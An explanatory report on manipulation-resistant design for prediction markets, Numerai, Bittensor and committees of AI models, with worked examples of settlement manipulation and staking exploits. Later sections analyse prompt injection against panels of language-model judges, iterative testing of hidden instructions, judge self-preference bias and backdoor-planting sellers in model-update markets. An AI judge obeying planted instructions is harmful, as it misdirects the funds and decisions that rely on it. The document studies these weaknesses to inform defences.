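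They then labelled as manipulated the tenth of contracts with the most unusual final burst of trading. Some of these contracts had a favourite with at least a 90 percent chance ten seconds before the end. When the burst went against the favourite, the favourite lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal contracts. A nearly decided contract hardly responds to small changes in bitcoin's price, so a dealer who had sold one would have almost nothing to protect by buying bitcoin. This weakens the innocent explanation that the bursts came from dealers protecting themselves.

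Suppose an attacker buys 20,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 5 cents each, for $1,000. At a 34 percent success rate the contracts pay $6,800 on average, so the attack is profitable on average if pushing the bitcoin price costs less than $5,800. The attacker can resell the bitcoin bought for the push, so the push costs only the loss on resale, plus fees. Buying $2 million of bitcoin and selling it 0.02 percent lower loses $400 before fees.

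Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them. Together these accounts gained $8.2 million in those contracts and roughly broke even elsewhere. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated contracts. An earlier version of the paper gave a much smaller estimate, a net transfer of $1.28 million from ordinary traders, according to Heid (2026), *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*. Both totals need some caution, because a group chosen for its profits will include some lucky traders, and the $7.6 million includes losses that ordinary traders would have made anyway. They lost $221 per normal contract and $4,715 per manipulated one.

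More bettors don't protect a contract like this, because they add to the money an attacker can win without making bitcoin harder to move. Having more people trade bitcoin itself does help. Of the manipulated contracts, 44 percent fell on weekends, when bitcoin trading is thinner, compared with 27 percent of normal ones.

Taking the settlement price from many sources didn't help Polymarket much either. The data service Chainlink collects prices from many exchanges through several independent companies and takes the median at two stages, which protects against one faulty exchange or one dishonest company. But traders who profit from price differences between exchanges keep prices on all the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a price change on Binance soon spreads to the others. As a result, all the sources reported the same manipulated price.

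In Dai and colleagues' model, manipulation makes the bitcoin price at settlement less informative, which is the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's conclusion. Dai and colleagues assume a fixed chance that an informed trader arrives, so a manipulator attracts no extra research. In Hanson and Oprea's model, informed traders respond to the higher returns, but ten seconds leaves them little time to do that. Even people who never trade with a manipulator lose in Dai and colleagues' model, because bitcoin dealers come to expect manipulation and respond less to late buying. In one example, a contract that costs 50 cents then has only a 47 percent chance of paying an ordinary buyer.

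### Making the answer harder to move

A longer contract gives bitcoin more time to move too far from the starting price for a last-second push to change the outcome. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, the final trading imbalance rose by only 7 percent, and the researchers detected no effect on bitcoin's price.

In August 2026, about a month after Bloomberg reported the study's first version, Polymarket adopted a different remedy and began settling the five-minute contracts on an average price. From 14 August, the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds now moves the settlement price by a sixth as much. Bursts of trading against a favourite with at least a 90 percent chance succeeded 27 percent of the time in the eleven weeks before the change and 2.5 percent of the time in the eleven weeks after it. The accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated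 contracts before the change made $8,000 afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as lucky accounts stopped being lucky, but luck can't explain why the bursts succeeded less often.

Averaging many people's bets can't help when one person decides the outcome. Meir gives the example of a bet on whether a particular referee will show a red card in the first half of a match. The referee can make either answer true, no matter how many people have bet or how carefully they have studied the teams.

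Other questions depend on how someone interprets the wording. Suppose a platform lets holders of a tradable token vote on disputed answers, with one vote per token. If holders of 10 million tokens normally vote, an attacker who buys slightly more than 10 million can outvote them all. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the attack costs only the fall in their value. If the tokens cost $1 each and lose 30 percent, that is about $3 million. The attack would lose money in a market with $1 million at stake, but it might be profitable in one with $50 million. Each new bettor adds to what the attacker can win without raising the price of the votes.

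## Numerai and Bittensor: standing markets that pay for model outputs

When a prediction market lets token holders vote on disputed answers, anyone who buys enough tokens can choose the answer. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for running AI models, sets every payment by token-weighted vote. Numerai, a hedge fund that collects stock predictions from the public, also asks participants to put up tokens, but it scores their predictions against share prices. Participants in both have had years to look for weaknesses.

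### How Numerai turns predictions into trades

Numerai, a fund Richard Craib founded in 2015, gives away market data. Participants, many using pseudonyms, train models on the data and submit predictions in each round. The fund then trades on the Stake-Weighted Meta Model, an average in which each submission counts in proportion to the tokens staked on it. If three participants stake 60, 30 and 10 tokens and rate a stock at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the combined rating is 0.70. A submission with no stake receives a score but doesn't affect the average.

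Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* puts the fund's assets at more than $900 million in December 2026, up from about $540 million a year earlier. In July, Numerai said that participants had staked more than 1.1 million of its NMR tokens and that active accounts had more than doubled in a year. In August it paid out NMR worth $356,930. Some submitters are now AI agents, which can do the research, submit predictions and place stakes themselves, according to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026*.

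The share prices that determine Numerai's scores are hard to manipulate. To make a bad model look good, an attacker would have to move many prices in the right directions and hold them there for weeks, whereas on Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts an attacker had to move one price for a few seconds. Numerai itself is an easier target, because it defines what counts as a good prediction and calculates the scores. Its blockchain contract checks that each participant receives the amount Numerai announced, but not that Numerai scored the predictions correctly.

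### From free entries to staked ones

Numerai first paid its prizes in bitcoin and required no stake. One early participant recalls in the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?* that some people uploaded thousands of random predictions. The rules allowed one account per person, but people often broke this rule, and finding and removing groups of connected accounts took a lot of time. As in Deep Funding's prize contest, people could submit an extra entry for another chance at a prize without risking a loss.

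Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017), in *Numeraire*, proposed stakes for a different reason, to discourage overfitting to historical data. Under their plan, a participant names a confidence c, the number of NMR they would stake to win one dollar, and an amount s to stake. Numerai then waits for new data. If the model does better than predicting 50 percent every time, the participant receives s/c dollars and gets the stake back. If it doesn't, Numerai destroys the stake. Numerai pays the most confident participants first and stops when the prize pool runs out.

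Let p be the probability that the model beats the 50 percent answer on new data, and let e be the number of NMR that one dollar buys. Staking pays on average when

p × s/c > (1 − p) × s/e, which means p > c/(c + e)

If a dollar buys 2 NMR, someone who bids a confidence of 6 needs a model with at least a 75 percent chance of success to break even. Random predictions have at best about an even chance, so they make money only at bids below 2. If enough people with good models bid more than that, they use up the prize pool and the random entries win nothing. Enough competition from good models therefore makes fake entries worthless without anyone checking identities.

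Numerai has since replaced the auction with a formula. Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, a participant stakes at least 0.1 NMR on a model in a round and can't withdraw it until Numerai has finished scoring. For rounds that opened from 6 November 2026, scoring takes 60 days and the return on the stake is

8 × accuracy score + 32 × contribution score

A model that scores 0.02 for accuracy and 0.01 for contribution earns 48 percent of its stake. A participant can earn at most 200 percent of the stake and can lose all of it. Numerai destroys the NMR that participants lose.

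Since the return is a percentage of the stake, a participant gains nothing by splitting a stake between accounts, as in the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Unlike that mechanism, Numerai pays winners from its own reserve, which held about 3.1 million NMR in July, so a participant can make money even when everyone else performs well too.

### Paying for what a model adds

An accurate model is worth little to the fund if it repeats what the combined model already contains. The contribution score measures the part that is new. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* explains the basic calculation. Numerai puts the submission and the combined model on the same scale, removes from the submission whatever the two have in common, and checks how well the remainder matches the actual returns. In symbols,

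contribution = a − ρ × m

where a is the submission's covariance with the returns (a measure of how closely the two move together), m is the combined model's, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. Suppose m is 0.03. A submission with the same 0.03 and a correlation of 0.9 contributes only 0.003. A weaker submission with 0.02 and a correlation of 0.3 contributes 0.011, nearly four times as much.

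A perfect copy of the combined model contributes nothing. If many participants stake on the same predictions, they pull the combined model towards those predictions, which raises ρ and lowers their own pay. Participants therefore have a reason to look for models whose errors differ from everyone else's.

Numerai once announced that it would pay for contribution alone, because its own benchmark models were already accurate. Some participants objected. In the thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, one pointed out that if the combined model became perfect, every contribution would be zero, and the participants who had built the model and risked money on it would earn nothing. Another wondered whether past payouts had already covered that work. Numerai kept a smaller payment for accuracy. It set the contribution multiplier at three times the accuracy multiplier from January 2026, five times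 from August and four times from November.

### Three accounts that could not lose together

A stake only deters people who might lose it. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes a way to avoid that risk, called the "p, 1-p attack". A participant submits a volatile model from one account and its exact opposite from another, with equal stakes, so one account gains what the other loses. At the time, Numerai also paid a bonus to models high on its leaderboard, with no matching penalty for those at the bottom, so the owner of both accounts could collect the bonus at no risk.

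The version Numerai found used three accounts named Madmin, Madmax and The_Guy. Each began staking 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019, and their scores added up to zero in every round. In less than six months, their combined 120 NMR grew to 222, of which Madmin held 167.

Numerai decided to cancel the gains and ban the accounts, but then changed its mind. It let the owner keep the money and only excluded the accounts from the leaderboard for the bonus's last 100 days. It noted that the owner had never evened out the stakes, so once Madmin's stake had grown, one account's losses no longer offset another's gains and the owner was taking a real risk. Numerai also said that participants shouldn't have to guess what it would consider cheating, and that it was Numerai's own job to write rules nobody could exploit.

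The caps Numerai introduced in November 2026 contain a similar asymmetry. Suppose someone stakes 10 NMR on a model and 10 on its opposite. If the first model scores 0.04 for both accuracy and contribution, it returns 160 percent and earns 16 NMR. The opposite model can lose only 10, so the owner makes 6 NMR. The pair breaks even whenever both returns are under 100 percent. Under the earlier rules, which capped gains and losses at 100 percent, the pair could never come out ahead. How much this is worth depends on how often a model returns more than 100 percent, and Numerai was still scoring the first rounds with the new caps in early December. The two submissions cancel out in the combined model, so the fund would be paying for predictions that add nothing to it.

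Random predictions don't lose money on average under this formula either, because they are as likely to score above zero as below it. Their owner mainly bears risk, which an opposite pair removes. Numerai planned another deterrent for rounds from 14 November, a penalty for churn, which measures how much a model's predictions change over time. Participants keep all of their gains up to a churn of 0.1, but only

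2 / (1 + e^(10 × (churn − 0.1)))

of them above it, or 24 percent at a churn of 0.3. They still bear their losses in full. Someone who submits fresh random numbers every round should therefore lose money. Two steady models that happen to be opposites would pass.

An attacker might instead want to steer the fund's trades, for example towards a stock the attacker already owns. To supply a tenth of the combined model round after round, the attacker would have to add about 122,000 NMR to the 1.1 million that others have staked. That amount would double if the others had staked twice as much, but a thousand new participants who stake nothing wouldn't change it.

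### How Bittensor pays for AI outputs

Bittensor has no outside event like a share price to settle who was right, because much of what it buys, such as answers to prompts, has no agreed correct value. It divides the work among subnets, which are separate markets for one kind of output each. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how a subnet worked until February 2025:

1. The subnet's creator defines a task and a way of scoring it.
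2. Miners, the submitters in this system, run models that do the task.
3. Validators send the miners requests, grade the answers and submit a weight for each miner.
4. Every 360 blocks of the blockchain, the network combines the weights and pays out newly created tokens, called TAO. Miners get 41 percent, validators and their backers 41 percent and the creator 18 percent.

A validator's weights count in proportion to its stake in TAO. The stake includes tokens that other people, called delegators, place with the validator in return for a share of its earnings, so a validator can have more influence than its own tokens would give it.

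The aggregation rule, called Yuma Consensus, is meant to stop validators from favouring their own miners. For each miner, it finds the highest weight backed by validators who together hold at least half the stake, and lowers any higher weight to that level.

Suppose honest validators hold 90 percent of the stake and give miner X a weight of 0.2 and its only rival 0.8. X's owner also runs a validator, which holds the other 10 percent and gives X 0.9 and the rival 0.1. If the network simply added up the weights by stake, X's share of the miners' pay would rise from 20 to 27 percent. Yuma Consensus cuts the 0.9 to 0.2, so X's share rises only to 21.5 percent. X still gains because the network cuts high weights but doesn't raise low ones, so the rival's 0.1 counts in full.

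The owner also loses income as a validator. Validators earn through bonds, which entitle them to a share of what each miner's success brings in. The network calculates bonds from an adjusted weight,

(1 − β) × original weight + β × clipped weight

where β sets how severe the penalty is. With β at 0.5, the owner's weight for X counts as 0.55. Once the bonds have settled, the owner's validator has 23 percent of the bonds in X but only about 1 percent of those in the rival. Its share of the validators' pay falls from 10 to about 6 percent. Since miners and validators receive equal totals, the owner loses more than twice as much from the lie as X gains.

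The same lie would be very profitable with 51 percent of the stake. The network would accept the 0.9 for X and cut the honest validators' 0.8 for the rival to 0.1. X would then collect 85 percent of the miners' pay. Bittensor describes the rule as resistant to attack "when majority stake is honest", but the calculation gives no protection otherwise.

### Validators who copy one another

A validator can earn well without evaluating anything. The network publishes every validator's weights so that anyone can check the payments, and it pays validators more when they agree with the consensus. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who submit copies of the published weights. They save the cost of testing miners and can even earn more than an honest validator, whose weights differ slightly from the consensus because its tests contain some random error.

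If twenty validators have equal stakes and nineteen copy the twentieth, the consensus is one validator's opinion. Anyone who bribes or misleads that validator changes all twenty votes.

Copying can also freeze the scores. Suppose copiers with 60 percent of the stake repeat the last consensus, which gave a certain miner 0.1. The miner then installs a much better model, and honest validators with the other 40 percent raise their weight to 0.3. The network cuts the honest weights back to 0.1 because no higher weight has the support of validators holding half the stake. The miner gains nothing from the improvement, and the honest validators are penalized for raising their weights. Adding miners to such a subnet would increase competition for the work but would no longer affect who gets paid.

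Bittensor tries to discourage validators from copying each other's weights by delaying publication, a feature it calls Commit Reveal. Validators submit encrypted weights that nobody can read until a set time. Bittensor expects the weights to be out of date by then, so anyone who copies them will differ from the new consensus and earn less. Subnet owners decide whether to use the feature. Metaculus hides its bots' forecasts for a similar reason, but each Metaculus question closes and an event decides the answer, whereas Bittensor's validators must grade the same miners repeatedly.

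The delay works only if the miners' relative quality changes while the weights are secret. In a subnet where the same miners stay on top for months, old weights are nearly as useful to copy as new ones. According to Bittensor's *commit-weights*, the network applies the weights only when it decrypts them, so the delay also makes honest miners who improve wait longer for their reward. Encryption doesn't stop two validators from sharing their scores privately.

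Bittensor has also changed how it pays. Its *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a version in which the bond between each validator and each miner adjusts at its own speed. Earlier versions used one speed for all bonds.

### Will a dishonest minority shrink?

The project's founders argued that time would weaken dishonest groups. In the early design that Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021), in *BitTensor*, set out, the models rated one another directly, and a "cabal" was a group whose members gave each other high ratings they hadn't earned. The network would multiply each participant's rating by a trust score, which for a group holding a share x of the total stake is

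1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (x − 0.5)))

At 49 percent this comes to 0.475, and at 51 percent to 0.525, so a cabal with 49 percent receives only 46.5 percent of the new tokens. Its share of all tokens falls, which lowers its trust and then its income again. In Rao and colleagues' simulation, where the token supply grows by 10 percent at each step, the cabal's share drops to 41 percent after 11 steps and to about 0.01 percent after 100.

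The calculation does not depend on which group is honest, so if the cabal starts with 51 percent, the honest participants shrink to 0.01 percent just as fast. The simulation also assumes that neither group buys more tokens, although a cabal at 49 percent could reverse the result by buying only a little more.

Honest holders must also take part. Rao and colleagues recognised that idle stake would weaken the honest side, and proposed reducing the influence of any stake that isn't connected to the main network. But if a cabal has 30 percent of the stake, active honest participants have 25 percent and the remaining 45 percent is idle, the cabal would still have about 55 percent of the active stake.

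### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun measured how many wallets make up the majority, though it is hard to observe whether honest people hold it. They work at FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI platform. They collected 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025.

In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets together held 51 percent of the stake. In such a subnet with 1,000 wallets, fewer than ten would have to cooperate to control a majority. Stake tended to be less concentrated in subnets that were older or had more wallets, but in some with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, less than 1 percent of wallets still held a majority.

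The 1 percent figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because most of the wallets belong to miners, who need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held 66 percent in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also report a standard index of concentration, whose median value corresponds to about 11 holders with equal stakes, six of whom would form a majority. One person may own several wallets, which would make the real number smaller. But a large validator's wallet may hold the tokens of many delegators, who could move them if they noticed dishonest scoring.

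Lui and Sun then measured the correlation between stakes and earnings, where 1 means the two rise exactly in step and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation with reward | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. For validators, this is partly intended, since the formula pays them in proportion to stake. The result for miners is more troubling, because their pay formula doesn't include their own stake, and miners with larger stakes didn't perform noticeably better. However, the performance measure is how far validators agree about a miner, which can be high for poor work if validators copy one another or favour the same miners. The table therefore can't establish how well Bittensor pays for useful outputs.

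The data end just before an upgrade on 13 February 2025 that changed how Bittensor divides new tokens among subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide the split, which now depends on how much people stake in each subnet. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration but couldn't yet measure the effect.

### The price of an identity and the weight of money

Numerai and Bittensor both rely on stakes more than identity checks to make fake participants pointless, so in both systems influence follows wealth.

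Concentrated stakes do less harm at Numerai than on Bittensor. A participant who supplies half of Numerai's combined model can mislead the fund for a while, but Numerai destroys part of their stake each round that their predictions are worse than chance. Share prices decide the scores regardless of who holds the tokens, so influence gradually passes to people with better models. On Bittensor, the largest token holders decide the scores. The network measures dishonesty against the majority's scores, so a dishonest majority isn't penalized. Under the formulas that Lui and Sun describe, even a dishonest minority loses only future income and keeps its stake.

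Lui and Sun propose limiting the influence of large holders. They tested a cap that ignores the part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile of all wallets. With the cap, an attacker would have needed about 20 percent of wallets for a majority in the median subnet, up from 1 or 2 percent.

That test applied the cap to existing wallets, but a cap would give owners a strong reason to split their tokens among more wallets. If the cap were 1,000 TAO, a holder with 50,000 TAO in one wallet would lose 98 percent of their influence. They could get all of it back by dividing the tokens equally among fifty wallets. Lui and Sun's gentler alternatives have the same weakness. If votes grew with the square root of the stake, 10,000 TAO would count as 100 in one wallet but as 1,000 if split equally among a hundred. To cap each person's influence, the network would need a way to identify which wallets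 belong to the same person.

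## Combining many models: medians, fake participants and shared errors

An institution can give every model one vote, or take the median of their answers, rather than weight submissions by the money behind them, as Numerai and Bittensor do. The result then depends on how many models fail at the same time and how many belong to the attacker.

### Five models and one shared weakness

Suppose a foundation funds a project only if a majority of five models recommends it. Applicants hide instructions in their applications, and such an instruction fools each model 20 percent of the time. If the models fail independently, the chance that at least three of them follow it is

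10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6 percent. With 25 models it falls to about 0.04 percent.

Now suppose the models share a weakness, and 10 percent of instructions exploit it and fool all five. To keep each model's overall rate at 20 percent, the remaining instructions must fool it 11.1 percent of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. Those instructions fool a majority only 1.15 percent of the time, so the total is

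0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.110

or 11 percent. Voting still nearly halves the risk of relying on one model. But more models can remove only the last percentage point, and a thousand of them would still fail 10 percent of the time.

These figures assume the applicant tries only one instruction. An applicant who can run the same models can test 20 instructions before applying. If each instruction has a separate 10 percent chance of exploiting the models' shared weakness, at least one will work 88 percent of the time, no matter how many models vote. Against 25 independent models, 20 tries would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

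The floor doesn't require a weakness that fools every model at once. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that one exists whenever the models' errors depend partly on a difficulty they all share. As the number of models grows, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is each model's error rate, ρ measures how much the shared difficulty matters (from 0 to 1) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20 percent of the time, the floor is about 5 percent when ρ is 0.25 and 12 percent when ρ is 0.5.

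A simpler measure converts a group of models into an equivalent number of independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from older work on juries:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. In the example with the shared weakness, ρ is 0.44, so the five models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that number above 2.25. This assumes that the models answer separately, since agents that see one another's work can also copy one another's cheating.

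### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42 percent of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 percent and 33 percent.

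On Helm, shared errors were linked more strongly to accuracy than to ownership. When both models in a pair were wrong, two from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often, even if different companies had made them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy. An institution that picks the best model from each of five companies may therefore get less independence than the number of companies suggests.

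On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An organiser could use the same comparison to look for entrants who submit one model under two names, although a careful cheat could alter some answers to avoid detection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91 percent, halfway between 82 percent and perfect agreement, they score 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they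 are. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Neither study can show how much of this similarity comes from the questions themselves. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer, and the benchmark will count it as a shared error. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

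Four studies from 2026 measured the effect on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the models judged the output of other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *Unanimously Bullish* compared trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The jury formula gives the number of effective votes for the forecasters.

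| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 6 leading judges | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | about 0.4 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 trading models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The trading models were each right about 60 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9 percent of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, so voting didn't improve accuracy.

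The forecasting figure needs more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but some correlation is unavoidable when events are uncertain. Two forecasters who both give an event a 50 percent chance will miss by the same amount whatever happens, even if they reached that estimate separately.

### Choosing models for their differences

Using models from several companies isn't enough to get different errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one (a model anyone can download) was only 0.07.

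The open-weight judges were also less accurate, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose one judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and an institution adds two fully independent judges, each wrong 30 percent of the time. The majority vote of the three is wrong 13 percent of the time, which is worse than the first judge alone. The weaker judges may still be worth including if the institution fears an attack that works only on the leading models.

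*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked for a way to combine models that make different errors without losing accuracy. It picked the 200 most diverse groups of models and compared their majority votes with those of equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the gains were mostly small. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, came on Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered because no answer won the vote. That trade-off might suit an institution that can send unanswered cases to a person.

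Another option is to find the best model and ignore the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model was right 90.5 percent of the time and the majority answer 84.3 percent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Finding the best model requires a trusted answer key, and relying on that model alone brings back a single point of failure.

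Weighting the votes by accuracy helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best weights closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy nine independent judges would have achieved, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.

The company Fortytwo reports a much larger gain from having models compare one another's answers in pairs and giving more weight to models with good records. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, report 85.9 percent accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote of the same models. This is compatible with the smaller gain from reweighting, because comparing written answers adds information about their quality, while reweighting only recombines the existing votes.

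### From honest mistakes to planted instructions

These correlations don't measure how often an attack on one model works on another, because two models can miss the same legal question without being vulnerable to the same trick. Text written to manipulate one model often works on others, though less reliably. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that a single hostile prompt can make similar agents fail together, and that whoever is monitoring them may mistake the failure for agreement. It doesn't include measurements of such attacks.

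A majority vote can help even when some models are vulnerable. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an attack can't change the majority's answer if more than half of the models keep giving that answer. It also reports that committees have made AI judges more resistant to planted instructions. Larin and colleagues found that noisy or hostile text reduced their system's accuracy by 0.12 percent, compared with 6.20 percent for a single model. But much of that text was merely distracting, and an attacker who had studied the system might reduce its accuracy further.

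When the judge is a model, a submitter may not need to plant anything to gain an advantage. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others and found that each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored higher, 51 percent to 41. A submitter could exploit this bias by entering a model built on the same base as the judge.

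### When fake entries outnumber honest ones

The median protects well against extreme entries. Suppose 20 honest submitters propose amounts spread evenly between $4,000 and $6,000 for a project, and the project's owner adds fake entries that each propose $1 million. One fake raises the average from $5,000 to about $52,000 but barely moves the median. Ten fakes raise the median to about $5,500. Nineteen can't push it above $6,000, but 21 raise it to $1 million.

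In statistics, a rule's breakdown point is the share of bad entries it can absorb before they can move the result arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median and zero for the average. Below one half, bad entries can still move the median, but only within the range of the honest entries. If honest submitters had proposed anything from zero to $100,000, the same ten fakes could have moved the median by about $26,000.

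Each extra honest entrant forces the attacker to add one more fake participant, but shared errors reduce the number of fakes needed. Against 20 honest models, the attacker needs 21 fakes for a majority. If a hidden instruction fools 6 of the 20, only 14 still resist, and the attacker needs just 9 fakes. Each fooled model reduces the number needed by two, because it stops opposing the attacker and also counts toward the attacker's majority.

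### Fake sellers in markets for model updates

Designers have tried to do better than the median by filtering out suspicious entries. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2026) tested such filters in a simulated market. A hospital wants to improve a diagnostic model, and other clinics train the model on their own patient records. The clinics sell the hospital the resulting updates (changes to the model's internal numbers) without handing over the records. A broker uses a filter to choose which updates to accept, and the hospital pays for those. Hospitals and drug companies already train models together in this way, but no paid market for updates operates at scale.

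The researchers tested 11 filters and a method with no filter on five datasets. Normally, three of the ten sellers were dishonest and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose. On the main image test, every filter accepted more than 20 percent of the dishonest sellers, left the model's accuracy below 40 percent, or both. Without a filter, the accuracy was 46 percent.

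A filter called MartFL groups similar updates together and rejects those far from the main group. Fake sellers can take over that group by estimating the centre of the honest updates and submitting many nearly identical updates close to it. The dense cluster pulls the centre towards itself, and honest clinics with unusual patients start to look like outliers. MartFL accepted 80 percent of the fake sellers when the attacker had to estimate the centre by probing, and 98 percent when the attacker knew it exactly.

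The percentages refer to the share of fake sellers that get paid, although Song and colleagues describe this as capturing most of the available revenue. If there were three fake sellers and seven honest ones, and MartFL accepted the honest ones at its usual rate of 62.5 percent, the fakes would collect about 35 percent of the payments with partial knowledge and 40 percent with full knowledge. Their share would rise as the attack pushed out honest sellers.

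A seller working alone can learn to pass the filter by trial and error. It submits an update, sees whether the broker pays, and adjusts the next one. In two test runs against MartFL, this took 11 to 20 rounds, after which the filter accepted about 60 percent of such updates. The seller succeeded by making its updates more regular than honest ones. Song and colleagues calculate that the attack breaks even after about 31 rounds, but they count income missed during the learning phase as a cost. If that income is left out and submitting is free, the seller profits from the first payment.

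Another filter, FLTrust, compares each update with one that the buyer computes from its own data. In the image test, it accepted 96 percent of the dishonest sellers. A dishonest buyer can distort the comparison to favour one seller. In the simulation, the filter then accepted that seller every time and honest ones only 40 to 70 percent of the time. This distortion doesn't work on MartFL, which compares the sellers with one another. A broker therefore has to choose between comparing sellers with one another, which fake sellers can exploit by posing as the crowd, and using a reference that its owner can corrupt.

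MartFL became safer when the market grew from 10 sellers to 100, with 30 percent of them still dishonest. Its acceptance rate fell from 43 to 12 percent for dishonest sellers and rose from 64 to 80 percent for honest ones. The model's accuracy was 44.5 percent, so MartFL met the target that every filter had missed with ten sellers. Song and colleagues see this less favorably because the number of dishonest sellers paid in each round rose from 1.3 to 3.6, but those sellers' share of all payments fell from about 22 to 6 percent. The test used ordinary dishonest updates, so it doesn't show whether a large market would resist a coordinated cluster of fakes. Growth didn't help every filter. Multi-Krum rejected 98 percent of honest sellers in the larger market, and the model's accuracy fell to 3 percent.

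The number of honest competitors also depends on whether they get paid. Song and colleagues ran a market through five tasks, with honest sellers leaving after a set number of unpaid rounds. Under MartFL, when the limit was two rounds, only dishonest sellers remained at the end. When it was five rounds, five of the seven honest sellers stayed. The researchers suggest requiring collateral that sellers forfeit if an audit detects manipulation, much like the stakes at Numerai, but they didn't test this.

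### Weighting votes by reputation

A system can also reduce the influence of newcomers until they have proved themselves. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, tested this on a network whose members train a model together without a central organiser. After each round, at least three other members check whether a participant's update improves the model on a public set of test images. The participant's reputation is

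r = good results / (good results + bad results)

where older results gradually count for less. Everyone starts with one good and one bad result, so a new identity has a reputation of 0.5. Votes on whether to accept a new version of the model count in proportion to reputation, and approval requires 67 percent.

The researchers added 300 fake identities to a network of 1,000 honest participants. Weighting by reputation led to the right decision 84.2 percent of the time. Requiring each new identity to solve a computing puzzle did so 62.8 percent of the time, and weighting by a fixed stake did so 47.6 percent of the time.

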